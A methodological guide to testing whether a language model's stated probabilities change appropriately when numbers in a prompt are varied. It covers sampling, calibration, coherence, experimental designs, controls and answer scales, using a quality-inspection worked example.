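# Testing whether a language model's stated probability changes with the numbers in the prompt

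## What a stated probability is, and why numbers in the prompt test it

A user can ask a large language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini how likely a business is to survive or a treatment is to work, and the model will often give a figure such as 70%. A single figure is hard to check, because 70% is compatible with the business either surviving or failing. A tester can learn more by changing one number in the question, asking again, and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

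A model's *stated probability* is the number it writes when asked how likely a claim is to be true. Much of the research literature calls this "verbalized confidence". The *parameter* is the number in the prompt that the tester changes while keeping the rest of the wording fixed. A *sweep* is a series of prompts in which the parameter takes a planned list of values.

Take this prompt: "A small company has enough cash for N months at its present rate of spending. How likely is it that the company will still be trading two years from now? Answer with a probability between 0 and 1." The tester sends it with N set to 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48. Here are three sets of answers that might come back (the figures are illustrative):

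| Months of cash | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Following | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Erratic | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A *response curve* plots the average stated probability against the parameter's value. The flat curve looks wrong for this claim, because a company with three months of cash is much worse off than one with four years of it. If the claim were that no month has more than 31 days, an answer near 1 at every N would be right. A flat curve can therefore come from either firm knowledge or a failure to use the number. Stated probabilities also tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves them little room to move.

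The following curve moves in the right direction, but the table doesn't show that 0.30 is the correct figure for three months. The erratic curve gives a company with twelve months of cash far better prospects than one with twenty-four. That might be a fault in how the model handles the number, or it might be chance, since the same prompt can produce different answers. To find out, the tester has to send each prompt several times. A *run* is one call to the model with one prompt and no memory of other calls.

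The test changes a number rather than the wording because a paraphrase can shift the meaning of a question by an amount nobody can measure. Replacing 6 with 12 changes one thing by a known amount, and the tester can usually write down beforehand whether the stated probability should rise or fall. The tester can also use a number that has no bearing on the claim and could act only as an anchor, pulling the estimate towards itself.

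### How the number comes out

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a model generates text. The network uses the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Software then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again.

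A model samples a figure like "80%" in the same way as any other text. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to state their confidence, explains that after a prefix such as "Confidence:", each whole number from 0 to 100 has its own probability of being the next token. A *token probability* is the probability the model assigns internally to a piece of output text, which is different from a probability the model writes down.

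Suppose a model is about to state a number and assigns a probability of 0.50 to "80%", 0.30 to "75%", 0.15 to "90%" and 0.05 to "20%". (Real models may split one number into several tokens, but the principle is the same.) The token probability of "80%" is 0.50. If the model samples that token, the stated probability is 0.80. About one run in twenty will produce "20%", and a tester who made only that run would be badly misled about the model's usual answer. Over many runs, the average approaches 77%.

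*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the lottery. If token k has logit x_k, its probability at temperature T is

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the probabilities above hold at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 the chance of "80%" rises to about 0.68 and the average stated probability moves to 79%. At T = 2 the chance falls to 0.38 and the average to 73%. As T approaches 0, every run writes "80%". Perfect agreement between runs may therefore reflect the setting and nothing else. Some systems also restrict the lottery to the likeliest tokens. A rule that keeps the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability above 0.9 (this is *top-p* sampling) would remove "20%" from the example altogether and raise the average to 80%.

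Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no such restriction distorts least, because it reproduces the probabilities the network learned in training. Testers cannot always choose the temperature. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), who compared fifteen models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, could not set it for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models because the providers did not accept a temperature setting.

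Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so chance affects the reasoning before the model states a number. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

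### Two other things that pass for a model's confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence without asking it for a number. Keeling and Street illustrate two ways to do this with the film *Fight Club*. The first is to give the model the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and record the probability it assigns to the token "True", so 0.75 becomes a score of 75%. The second is to ask "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times and count the replies that name David Fincher, so 95 such replies give a score of 95%.

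These can differ from the stated probability and from each other. A tester cares about the probability of a claim, but a token probability applies to a token. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the claim, so their probabilities ought to be counted together, but Keeling and Street find no obvious way to include the probability of "probably" or "unsure". Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The average token score rose from 0.15 with a bare question to 0.73 with the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

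Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined the internals of several open models and found that the stated probability is more than the answer's token probability put into words. The internal signals behind the stated probability explained a substantial part of its variation that the answer's token probabilities did not. They also note that a practical reason to work with stated probabilities is that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities.

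Counting a model's repeated answers measures its degree of belief only if the randomness in those answers matches its uncertainty about the world. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers usually leave this assumption unstated. An experiment by Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, gives a reason for caution. They asked models to reply "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise, and got "0" nearly every time. In a genetics problem where the right policy was to pick gene A 40% of the time, all five models they tried worked out that policy and wrote it down, but then almost never picked A. Counting answers would have given a figure near zero, even though the models had written 40%.

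Yang and Zhang tested whether models can randomise on request, which is not quite the same as testing what they treat as likely, and their models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the experiment showed that the frequency of an answer and a probability in the text can differ enormously in the same reply. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares the three measures on the same questions with one older model, GPT-4.1 mini, and finds none of them reliable enough on its own to decide when the model should decline to answer.

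### Calibration, coherence and responsiveness

A stated probability can be good or bad in several ways, and it is easy to test for one of them and report another.

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often claims turn out true. For example, 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out true. Checking this requires knowing the outcomes.

Stated probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability. The chances of a claim and its denial must sum to 1, and a claim cannot be more likely than something it implies. Andrews and Sarkar measure coherence by treating the stated probabilities as prices and computing the profit that a bettor could lock in whatever happens, using a set of bets called a *Dutch book*. In one of their cases, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjoining ranges for a stock's return, which sum to 0.7833, but gave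 0.8167 to the two ranges taken together. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each part and sells a third of a unit of the whole makes about 0.011 whatever the stock does, so the test doesn't require knowing the actual return.

*Responsiveness* is the property a sweep measures directly. A responsive answer changes in the warranted direction when an input relevant to the claim changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant input changes.

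To see how far these can separate, imagine a bag of ten balls. The prompt gives the number of red ones, which is either 2 or 8, and asks how likely it is that a ball drawn at random is red, or is not red. Two imaginary models answer:

| | 2 red: "red" | 2 red: "not red" | 8 red: "red" | 8 red: "not red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

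Over many draws, with the four questions equally common, half of all the claims come true, so Model A is perfectly calibrated. Its answers for each bag sum to 1, so it is also coherent on these questions. But it ignores the only useful number in the prompt. Model B uses that number, and both of its answers move in the right direction when the number of red balls rises from 2 to 8. However, its answers sum to 1.30 for one bag and 1.35 for the other, and each answer is off by at least 0.10.

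Model A is less far-fetched than it looks. Matta and colleagues point out that a model which always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence carries no information about any particular question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty in which one scoring rule returned 0.5 every time. Its calibration error and its sensitivity score were both 0.00. The paper uses "sensitivity" to mean a change in confidence when the meaning of the answer being assessed changes.

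Calibration and coherence also depend on which questions the tester includes. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to everything. It is calibrated on a list of claims of which 70% are true, but it is incoherent because it would also give 0.7 to the denial of each claim. If the tester adds the denials to the list, the model is no longer calibrated, because only half the items are now true. Model A's coherence also depends on the questions. If the bag holds 2 red balls and the tester asks separately whether each of the ten balls is red, the ten probabilities have to sum to 2, but Model A's sum to 5.

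### What a sweep can establish without the true answer

Nobody knows the true probability that the small company survives, and it is not clear that a single company has one. A sweep can still catch errors, for example when logic alone fixes the direction of the curve. Suppose the parameter is N in the claim "the company will trade without interruption for the next N years". A company that trades without interruption for five years also does so for the first two, so the answer at N = 5 must not be higher than the answer at N = 2, whatever happens to the company.

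The argument is weaker when the number in the prompt is a company's months of cash. A company with more cash can have worse prospects without violating any rule of probability. It is sensible to expect the stated probability to rise with cash only because of ordinary knowledge about business, and a tester who reports a failure should state that reliance. In either case, the tester can measure whether the answer changed, in which direction, by how much, and whether the change recurred on repeated runs.

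A model that gave the five companies probabilities of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.25 would rank them correctly but might be far too pessimistic about all of them. The tester could detect this only by comparing the probabilities with outcomes, or by using a claim whose probability they can calculate.

A sweep also doesn't settle whether the model believes anything. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not match "true" beliefs, and the same is true of responsiveness. Keeling and Street are more sceptical. Because sampling comes between the model's internal state and the number it outputs, they do not accept a single report as direct evidence of a degree of belief, and they consider it an open question whether models have degrees of belief at all.

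The best evidence that stated probabilities are meaningful comes from Smolin and Wilder. They asked each model sixteen questions about every case, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. From the answers they inferred one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief. For the strongest models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of that inferred number, but for weak models it had much less. A strong model's stated probability is therefore a good guide to its answers to related questions, at least in the medical, game-playing and forecasting tasks they used. They grant that a sceptic could accept all these results and still not call the inferred number a belief.

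A high stated probability may not be stable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the strength of a belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs, and finds that claims with similar support can differ in stability. For example, a model might assign 0.9 to each of two claims, then drop to 0.4 on one of them when a number in the prompt changes. A sweep can detect that difference, but only for the parameter the tester chose to vary and within the range of values tested.

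## Choosing the claim, the numbers to vary and the expected answer

Before the first call to the model, the tester has to choose which number to vary and over what range, and write down how a good answer would change with it, which is easy to skip. A workable order is to write the claim, mark every number in the prompt, write down the expected curve, and only then pick the values to test.

### The claim and its numbers

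Quality inspection supplies a claim whose probability anyone with a calculator can check:

"A very large batch of items has a defect rate of 1%. Each item sells for $10. An inspector draws 50 items at random. How likely is it that at least one of the items drawn is defective?"

Call the defect rate d and the number of items drawn k. One item is sound with probability 1 − d, and all k items are sound with probability (1 − d)^k. The claim is true in every other case, so

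p = 1 − (1 − d)^k

The words "very large batch" matter because the formula assumes that removing the sample hardly changes the share of defects in what remains. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on the same assumption. If the batch held only 1,000 items, ten of them defective, a sample of 100 would contain at least one defective item with probability 0.653, while the formula gives 0.634. A tester using the formula would then mark a correct answer as slightly wrong.

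The claim should be one that somebody could settle as true or false by looking at the items, which rules out "The sample shows a quality problem". Small changes in wording can also change how the probability varies with k. "One of the items drawn is defective" could mean exactly one. At d = 1%, the probability of exactly one defect is 0.010, 0.091, 0.306, 0.370 and 0.033 for k = 1, 10, 50, 100 and 500. It rises and then falls because a large sample nearly always contains several defects. "The inspector finds a defect" also depends on the inspector's skill, and it may make the price relevant, since an inspector might look harder at expensive items.

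The numbers to mark in this prompt are 1%, $10, 50 and the easily overlooked "one" in "at least one", which a tester could also vary. NIST works through a plan in which an inspector draws 52 items and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. The probability of acceptance falls from 0.998 at a 1% defect rate to 0.502 at 7% and 0.115 at 12%. A threshold above one makes the formula longer, but the expected answer is still exact.

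Some numbers have to change together. If the prompt also gave the count of defective items in the batch, changing 1% to 10% without changing the count would make the prompt contradict itself. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) uses templates for its forecasting prompts, with a slot for each date and statistic, and shifts the current date and the date to forecast by the same amount.

### Writing down the expected curve

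For the inspection claim, the formula gives the expected curve:

| Defect rate | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.395 | 0.634 | 0.993 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.651 | 0.995 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

At a defect rate of 10%, the probability is at least 0.99 for 50 or more items. A model that answered 0.99 for 50, 100 and 500 items would be within one percentage point of the correct value each time. At a defect rate of 1%, the same answer would be badly wrong for 50 items, where the probability is 0.395.

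Few interesting claims have a formula for the expected answer, but a weaker expectation can still catch errors. Software engineers use *metamorphic testing* for programs whose correct output they don't know. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines this as stating a relation between two inputs and a relation that must then hold between their outputs. For example, if two inspection prompts differ only in the number of items drawn, the prompt with more items must not get a lower answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced two tests of this kind for language-processing models. In an *invariance test*, the tester changes something irrelevant and expects the same output. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester expects the output to change in a stated way. In a sweep, the expected curve is constant for the first test and rising or falling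 for the second.

A tester who expects the probability to rise needs to define "rising". In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied one property of a statement over seven levels, from least to most desirable, and recorded how often a model preferred that statement to others. Their strictest measure counts a curve as rising only if it never falls from one level to the next, so a curve that climbs from 0.10 to 0.90 fails if it dips once from 0.50 to 0.48. They call this measure deliberately unforgiving and also report more lenient ones. A tester who would overlook such a dip should write down beforehand how large a dip is acceptable. The tester should also decide beforehand on the smallest rise that counts, which *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, sets at five percentage points.

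When the evidence supports only a direction, the expected answer should specify the direction of change and not a formula. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged whether an AI had produced a text, after reading what share of the texts came from AI. Anyone who takes that share into account should answer "AI" more readily when it is higher. The paper also compares the models with an exact weight for the stated share, but uses that weight as a reference and not as a norm, because a sensible judge might give the stated share less weight in a changing environment.

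When a claim depends on a rule or deadline, its expected probability jumps between 0 and 1 at a threshold. Suppose the prompt says that company policy is to reject a batch if more than three of 52 items are defective, and that the inspector found N defective items. The probability that the policy requires rejection is 0 when N is 3 or less and 1 when N is 4 or more, because "more than three" excludes exactly three.

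Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises writing down the hypothesis and the test conditions before running anything, and reporting all the conditions afterwards, including the unfavourable ones. Take the small company with N months of cash. If the model's answer rose as N went from 24 to 48, a tester who hadn't written down the expected answer could call it a success. If it fell, the tester could explain that a company holding so much cash must have run out of ideas, so no result would count against the model.

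The tester can also get the expected curve wrong. Ajayi and colleagues began with 146 seven-level series, and only 100 passed an audit before the experiment. In the audit, a separate model chose between pairs of levels, argued for and against each step being a clear improvement, and ranked all seven levels from a shuffled list. For a test that varies numbers, two people who know the subject could each draw the expected curve without seeing the other's.

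### Choosing the values

NIST's *How do you select and scale the process variables?* gives this advice on choosing low and high settings: "Be bold, but not foolish." If the model uses the number, widely separated values should produce a large change in its stated probability, which is easier to distinguish from variation between runs. But a wide range helps only if the expected probability changes substantially across it. NIST warns that extreme settings can end up close to an asymptote, a level that a curve approaches without reaching. For example, at a defect rate of 1%, raising k from 500 to 5,000 only increases the probability from 0.993 to almost exactly 1.

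The formula shows where to look. The probability passes 0.5 at

k = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − d)

which is about 69 items at a defect rate of 1%, 7 at 10% and 6,900 at 0.01%. A sweep from 1 to 500 therefore covers almost the whole curve at 1%. At 0.01% it stays near the bottom. Without a formula, the tester has to guess where the answer should be near 0.5 and place values on both sides.

Testing two values can show whether the answer changes and in which direction, but not the shape of the curve. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods for testing investment models, makes the same point about charts that plot only a low and a high setting for each input. Yang and Zhang asked models to reply "1" with a requested probability, which they varied from 0 to 1, with 100 calls at each value. If a model followed the instruction, its share of "1" replies would rise in a straight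 line. For all eight models in this part of the study, the share instead followed something close to a step at 0.5, so all eight would have passed a test that used only 0 and 1. A two-point test of stated probabilities could miss a step in the same way.

The spacing of the values also matters. Suppose the tester sets k to 1, 125, 250, 375 and 500, which are roughly equal steps. At a defect rate of 1%, the expected answers are 0.010, 0.715, 0.919, 0.977 and 0.993. Most of the rise happens between the first two values, where the tester has no observations. Multiplying by five each time gives 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, with expected answers of 0.010, 0.049, 0.222, 0.715 and 0.998. Multiplying by a constant factor suits counts, prices and small rates, where the largest value can be thousands of times the smallest. Equal steps are better for a share that runs from 10% to 90%.

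If the tester expects the probability to jump at a threshold, the values next to the threshold matter most. For the rejection policy, N = 3 and N = 4 are more informative than N = 0 and N = 50, because a model that vaguely associates more defects with rejection would get the distant values right. If Yang and Zhang had used only multiples of 20%, they could have determined only that the jump was somewhere between 40% and 60%.

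At some extreme values the answer is certain. The claim is false if the inspector draws no items, and true if every item is defective and the inspector draws at least one. These cases are useful for checking the test software, but they read like trick questions and a model may treat them differently from an ordinary sample, so it is safer to analyse them separately.

Other extreme values change what the question means. A reader who sees a defect rate of 60% may suspect a misprint for 0.60%. A "small company" with 4,800 months of cash could last 400 years without earning anything, so it is hardly small in the ordinary sense. NIST also tells experimenters to check for impossible combinations, such as very low pressure with very high gas flow. A sample larger than the batch would be an impossible combination here.

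Aarnes and Setty (2025) ran into this problem in *NumPert*, where they altered numbers in real claims and asked models to check the claims against evidence. Some changes kept a true claim true and others were meant to make it false, and Aarnes and Setty checked the altered claims by hand. One change replaced each number with # signs. With no worked examples in the prompt, even the best model called only 26% of these claims false, often because models took the signs for placeholders and answered "true". But a claim with a hidden number is arguably neither true nor false, so the low score may reflect the altered question more than the models' ability. Aarnes and Setty designed their random replacements more carefully, giving each new number as many digits as the old one ("100,000" might become "423,823") so that its length could not affect the result.

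### One parameter at a time, or several together

The simplest design fixes a baseline, such as d = 1%, k = 50 and a price of $10. The tester changes one parameter, returns it to its baseline value, and moves on to the next. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain the appeal: if only one input has changed, any change in the output must come from that input. (With a language model, it could also come from chance.)

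The weakness is that the result depends on the baseline. At a defect rate of 0.01%, raising the sample size k from 1 to 100 increases the probability from 0.01% to about 1%. At a defect rate of 1%, the same change increases it from 1% to 63%. A tester who used the lower rate as the baseline would see an almost flat curve even if the model answered perfectly, and might conclude that sample size hardly matters.

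Saltelli and colleagues define an *interaction* as occurring when changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. If d starts at 0.01% and k at 1, raising only k to 100 adds about 0.010 to the probability, as does raising only d to 1%. Raising both adds 0.634.

Much of this interaction depends on the scale. A hundredfold rise from 0.01% to 1% barely shows on a graph that runs from 0 to 1. In *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), raising k from 1 to 100 adds 4.6 at the low defect rate and 5.1 at the high one, so the interaction nearly disappears. So the tester should record the scale along with the expected curve, and check that the answer format allows numbers as small as 0.01%.

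Saltelli and colleagues also make a geometric argument against changing one input at a time. If three inputs are the dimensions of a cube, changing them one at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points reached lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space. They conclude that the method is adequate only for linear models, yet about a third of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed used it. Most prompts in a sweep contain only two or three numbers worth varying, so the unexplored space matters less than interactions, which can arise with just two numbers.

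Interactions can also make an effect seem to come from the wrong input. *Comparing Simulated Emission from Molecular Clouds Using Experimental Design* (2014) reports that a one-at-a-time analysis of simulated gas clouds would have wrongly found that magnetic field strength had an effect. The apparent effect came from an interaction between the field and the speed of the gas. *TCARD* (2026), a paper on choosing experimental designs for prompts, notes that prompting techniques can interact too, since adding one may strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another.

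A *factorial design* varies the parameters together. The smallest version gives each parameter a low and a high value and tests every combination. For d and k, NIST's standard layout needs four prompts:

| Defect rate (X₁) | Items drawn (X₂) | X₁X₂ | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (−1) | 1 (−1) | +1 | 0.0001 |
| 1% (+1) | 1 (−1) | −1 | 0.010 |
| 0.01% (−1) | 100 (+1) | −1 | 0.010 |
| 1% (+1) | 100 (+1) | +1 | 0.634 |

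The handbook fits the model

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₁₂X₁X₂ + error

where β₁₂ measures the interaction. To estimate it, the tester multiplies each answer by its entry in the X₁X₂ column, adds the results and divides by four. For perfect answers this gives 0.154, almost as large as the coefficients for d and k, which are both 0.158. Without an interaction, β₁₂ would be zero.

The cost depends on how many values each parameter takes. With m parameters at L values each, one-at-a-time testing needs 1 + m(L − 1) prompts and a full grid needs L^m. For the three parameters in the inspection prompt, with 20 runs per prompt as an illustration, the totals are:

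| Design | Prompts | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, five values each | 13 | 260 |
| Full grid, five values each | 125 | 2,500 |
| Factorial, two values each | 8 | 160 |
| Half of the two-value factorial | 4 | 80 |
| One at a time from four baselines, two values each | 16 | 320 |

The two-value factorial uses calls efficiently because every call contributes to every comparison. Half of the 160 calls use the high k and half the low k, and the defect rate and price are split the same way. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* makes the same point about clinical trials, where factorial designs often need substantially fewer participants than separate experiments with the same statistical power. Two values per parameter can't reveal a curve's shape, so NIST recommends adding a point in the middle. At the middle point, d = 0.1% and k = 10, the expected answer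 is 0.010, far below the average of 0.164 for the four prompts above, so the response must be curved.

Cutting the factorial in half saves more calls but can produce a serious error. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which used 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes to small language models, warns of *aliasing*, where the experimenter cannot separate certain effects using only the chosen combinations. In the inspection example, the usual half design sets the price high when d and k are both low or both high, and low otherwise. The expected answers then average 0.317 at the high price and 0.010 at the low price. A model that gave these answers while ignoring the price would seem to raise its answer by 0.31 because of the price. *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a review of methods in biomaterials research, limits such designs to cases where the experimenter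 expects interactions to be negligible.

A compromise is to repeat the one-at-a-time test from several baselines. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (Yu and Joseph, 2026) attributes this method to a 1991 proposal by Morris. With l baselines and m parameters, it takes l(m + 1) prompts. The tester calculates each parameter's effect at every baseline, then takes the mean and standard deviation of those effects. For example, raising k from 1 to 100 adds 0.010, 0.624 and 0.900 at defect rates of 0.01%, 1% and 10%. The mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.46, which is large enough to show that the effect of k depends on the baseline.

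For most sweeps it makes sense to start with a factorial design with two values per parameter, then run a finer grid over the parameters that interact. If the tester also uses several wordings, they become another factor. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) gives an example to follow. It fixes the wordings in advance and combines them systematically with the evidence scenarios.

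### Two controls

The tester should plan two controls from the start. If the tester adds them later, the provider may have changed the model by then, and the tester will be choosing them after seeing the results.

A *positive control* is a matched claim whose probability must change with the same parameter. It shows that the test can detect movement, which matters when the main result is a flat curve. For the inspection claim at a defect rate of 10%, with k running from 50 to 500, the control lowers the defect rate to 1% and keeps the wording, values of k, answer format and model settings the same. The expected answer then rises from 0.395 to 0.993 as k increases.

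When no formula gives the expected probability for a claim, a second claim that can be settled by arithmetic can serve as a positive control. For the small company, this could be the claim that its cash will last at least twelve months at the present rate of spending. With N set to 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48, the stated probability should be 0 for the first two values and 1 for the other three. Ajayi and colleagues ran a similar check on preferences rather than probabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the higher of two levels of the same statement about 98% of the time, but when it compared those statements with unrelated ones, its average preference hardly changed with the level.

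The *irrelevant-number control* changes a number that should have no effect. In the inspection prompt this is the price, which the tester can set to $1, $10, $50, $100 and $500. These figures match the values of k, so any effect of the digits should appear in both sweeps. The defect rate and sample size stay at 1% and 50, which makes the correct answer 0.395, so an anchor could move the stated probability up or down. At a defect rate of 10% and a sample of 500, the correct answer would be so close to 1 that an upward shift would not show.

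The price is irrelevant only because the prompt gives the defect rate. Without that rate, a high price could be evidence of careful manufacture, and the model might reasonably change its answer with the price. For any supposedly irrelevant number, the tester should check whether a sensible reader could infer anything from it that the rest of the prompt leaves open.

The whole inspection test needs only 380 calls, with 19 prompts run 20 times each. Three defect rates and five sample sizes make 15 prompts with the price in the prompt held at $10, and the other four prices add one prompt each. The 1% row of the grid also serves as the positive control for the 10% row. Krishnamachari recommends running trials in shuffled order, so that a change in conditions partway through, such as a model update, does not affect only the trials for one value of a parameter.

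## Asking for the probability

A model could answer the inspection question with a percentage, a fraction, "very likely" or three paragraphs of hedging. The tester has to fix the form of the answer, and that choice affects the response curve. This version suits most sweeps:

> A very large batch of items has a defect rate of 1%. Each item sells for $10. An inspector draws 50 items at random.
>
> Statement: At least one of the items drawn is defective.
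>
> What is the probability that this statement is true? Use a scale from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true), with as many decimals as you need. Think the question through, then end with one line in the form "Probability: X%".

The ends of the scale have labels because a model can reverse the scale. In early trials for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), some models gave higher numbers to less likely events. The last line has an "X" where many prompts have a sample figure such as "72.5%", because the model's answer could be pulled toward that figure.

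### Why answers crowd at the ends and on round numbers

Most models use little of the scale, even when it is clear. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer quiz questions and arithmetic problems and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The three numbers each model used most made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 for 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were correct.

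Models also avoid the middle of the scale when the right answer is uncertain, so easy questions can't fully explain the pattern. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called ProbCOPA from 210 everyday inferences, such as from "There was an accident on the highway" to "Traffic was worse than usual". Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each conclusion from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models each rated it 30 times. The human ratings peaked near 0, 50 and 100, with many in between. The models rarely gave middling ratings, though GPT-5 gave them more often than the others. Model and human medians were close for conclusions that people found very likely or very unlikely, and differed more for the rest.

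When new participants rated 30 of the items, their averages correlated at 0.98 with the original ones, so the human ratings in the middle are not just noise. Kamath and colleagues also found that people's ratings of an item almost always varied more than a model's. That is weaker evidence of a fault, since thirty people differ in experience in a way that thirty runs of one model do not. Raising the temperature, giving the models personas, and having them reason more all did little to close the gap. Across the 30 items, more reasoning never significantly changed a model's median rating.

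Token probabilities partly explain why models favor multiples of five. Dai and Wang examined two open models at the point where they write the confidence figure. Among the most likely tokens, multiples of five had 92% of the probability in one model and 94% in the other. Dai and Wang attribute this to the frequency of round numbers in training text, which fits their data, although they did not test it directly. Even with random sampling at a temperature of 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five.

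To see how rounding hides movement, imagine a model that works out every inspection probability correctly and then rounds it to the nearest 5%:

| Defect rate | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is almost intact. In the top row, the model's answer stays at 0% while the true probability rises a hundredfold as the number of items goes from 1 to 100.

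Sampling at a temperature near 0 can also hide a change. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "95%" and 0.4 to "90%", and a new value of the parameter changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The average answer should rise from 93% to 94%, but at that temperature every run returns 95% for both prompts.

### The scale and the decimals

A scale from 0 to 1 with two decimals offers the same 101 answers as a scale of whole percentages. Kim and Kang got the same main result with both kinds of scale when they compared stated and token probabilities. The number of decimals is more likely to matter than the choice of scale. With two decimals on the 0–1 scale, 0.9951 and 0.9999 both round to 1.00. Allowing more decimals removes that limit, but the model may still give a round number such as 95%. Requiring three decimals makes the model write three digits, but doesn't show that it can tell 0.412 from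 0.415.

Dai and Wang recommend a coarser scale, from 0 to 20. With it, all seven models in that part of their study were better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. On an efficiency measure where 1 means no loss of information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. But a sweep tests whether the stated probability changes with the numbers in the prompt, and each step on a 0–20 scale is worth five percentage points. Even a perfect model would therefore produce exactly the table above, including the row of zeros. For small or large probabilities, 0–100 with decimals is better.

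Limiting the scale to the range where ratings cluster doesn't help either. When Dai and Wang made 60 the lowest possible rating, the models still gave ratings near 100, and their confidence became less informative. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings were clearly outside the permitted range.

The tester has to use the same scale throughout the sweep. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on sixteen scales. The scales differed in whether they allowed fractions, how many points they had and whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved a text's score by about a tenth of the scale on average, and moved roughly 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. Detailed scoring instructions did not reduce the effect. The models were rating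 texts, not giving probabilities, but if half the sweep used another scale, a shift of that size could easily be mistaken for an effect of the parameter.

The form "1 in N" suits rare events. For a defect rate of 0.01%, the correct answers at the five sample sizes are about 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 200, 1 in 100 and 1 in 20. These are all round numbers, so a model that tends to give round numbers can still answer correctly at every sample size. The form is awkward for probabilities above one half, where 0.993 becomes "1 in 1.007". In that range, a tester can ask for the probability of the opposite statement, that no item is defective. At a defect rate of 10%, this probability falls from about 1 in 194 at 50 items to 1 in 37,600 at 100. This approach assumes that the model's probabilities for a statement and its opposite add up to 1, which the tester should check on a few prompts. Dai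 and Wang did not include "1 in N" among their scales, so a pilot should also check that models use it reliably.

### Numbers or words

Testers may want to ask for a phrase such as "very likely", because some products show users such phrases. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked ten times for the probability that each expresses. The average answers put the expressions in the same order as a benchmark compiled from 20 studies of people. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

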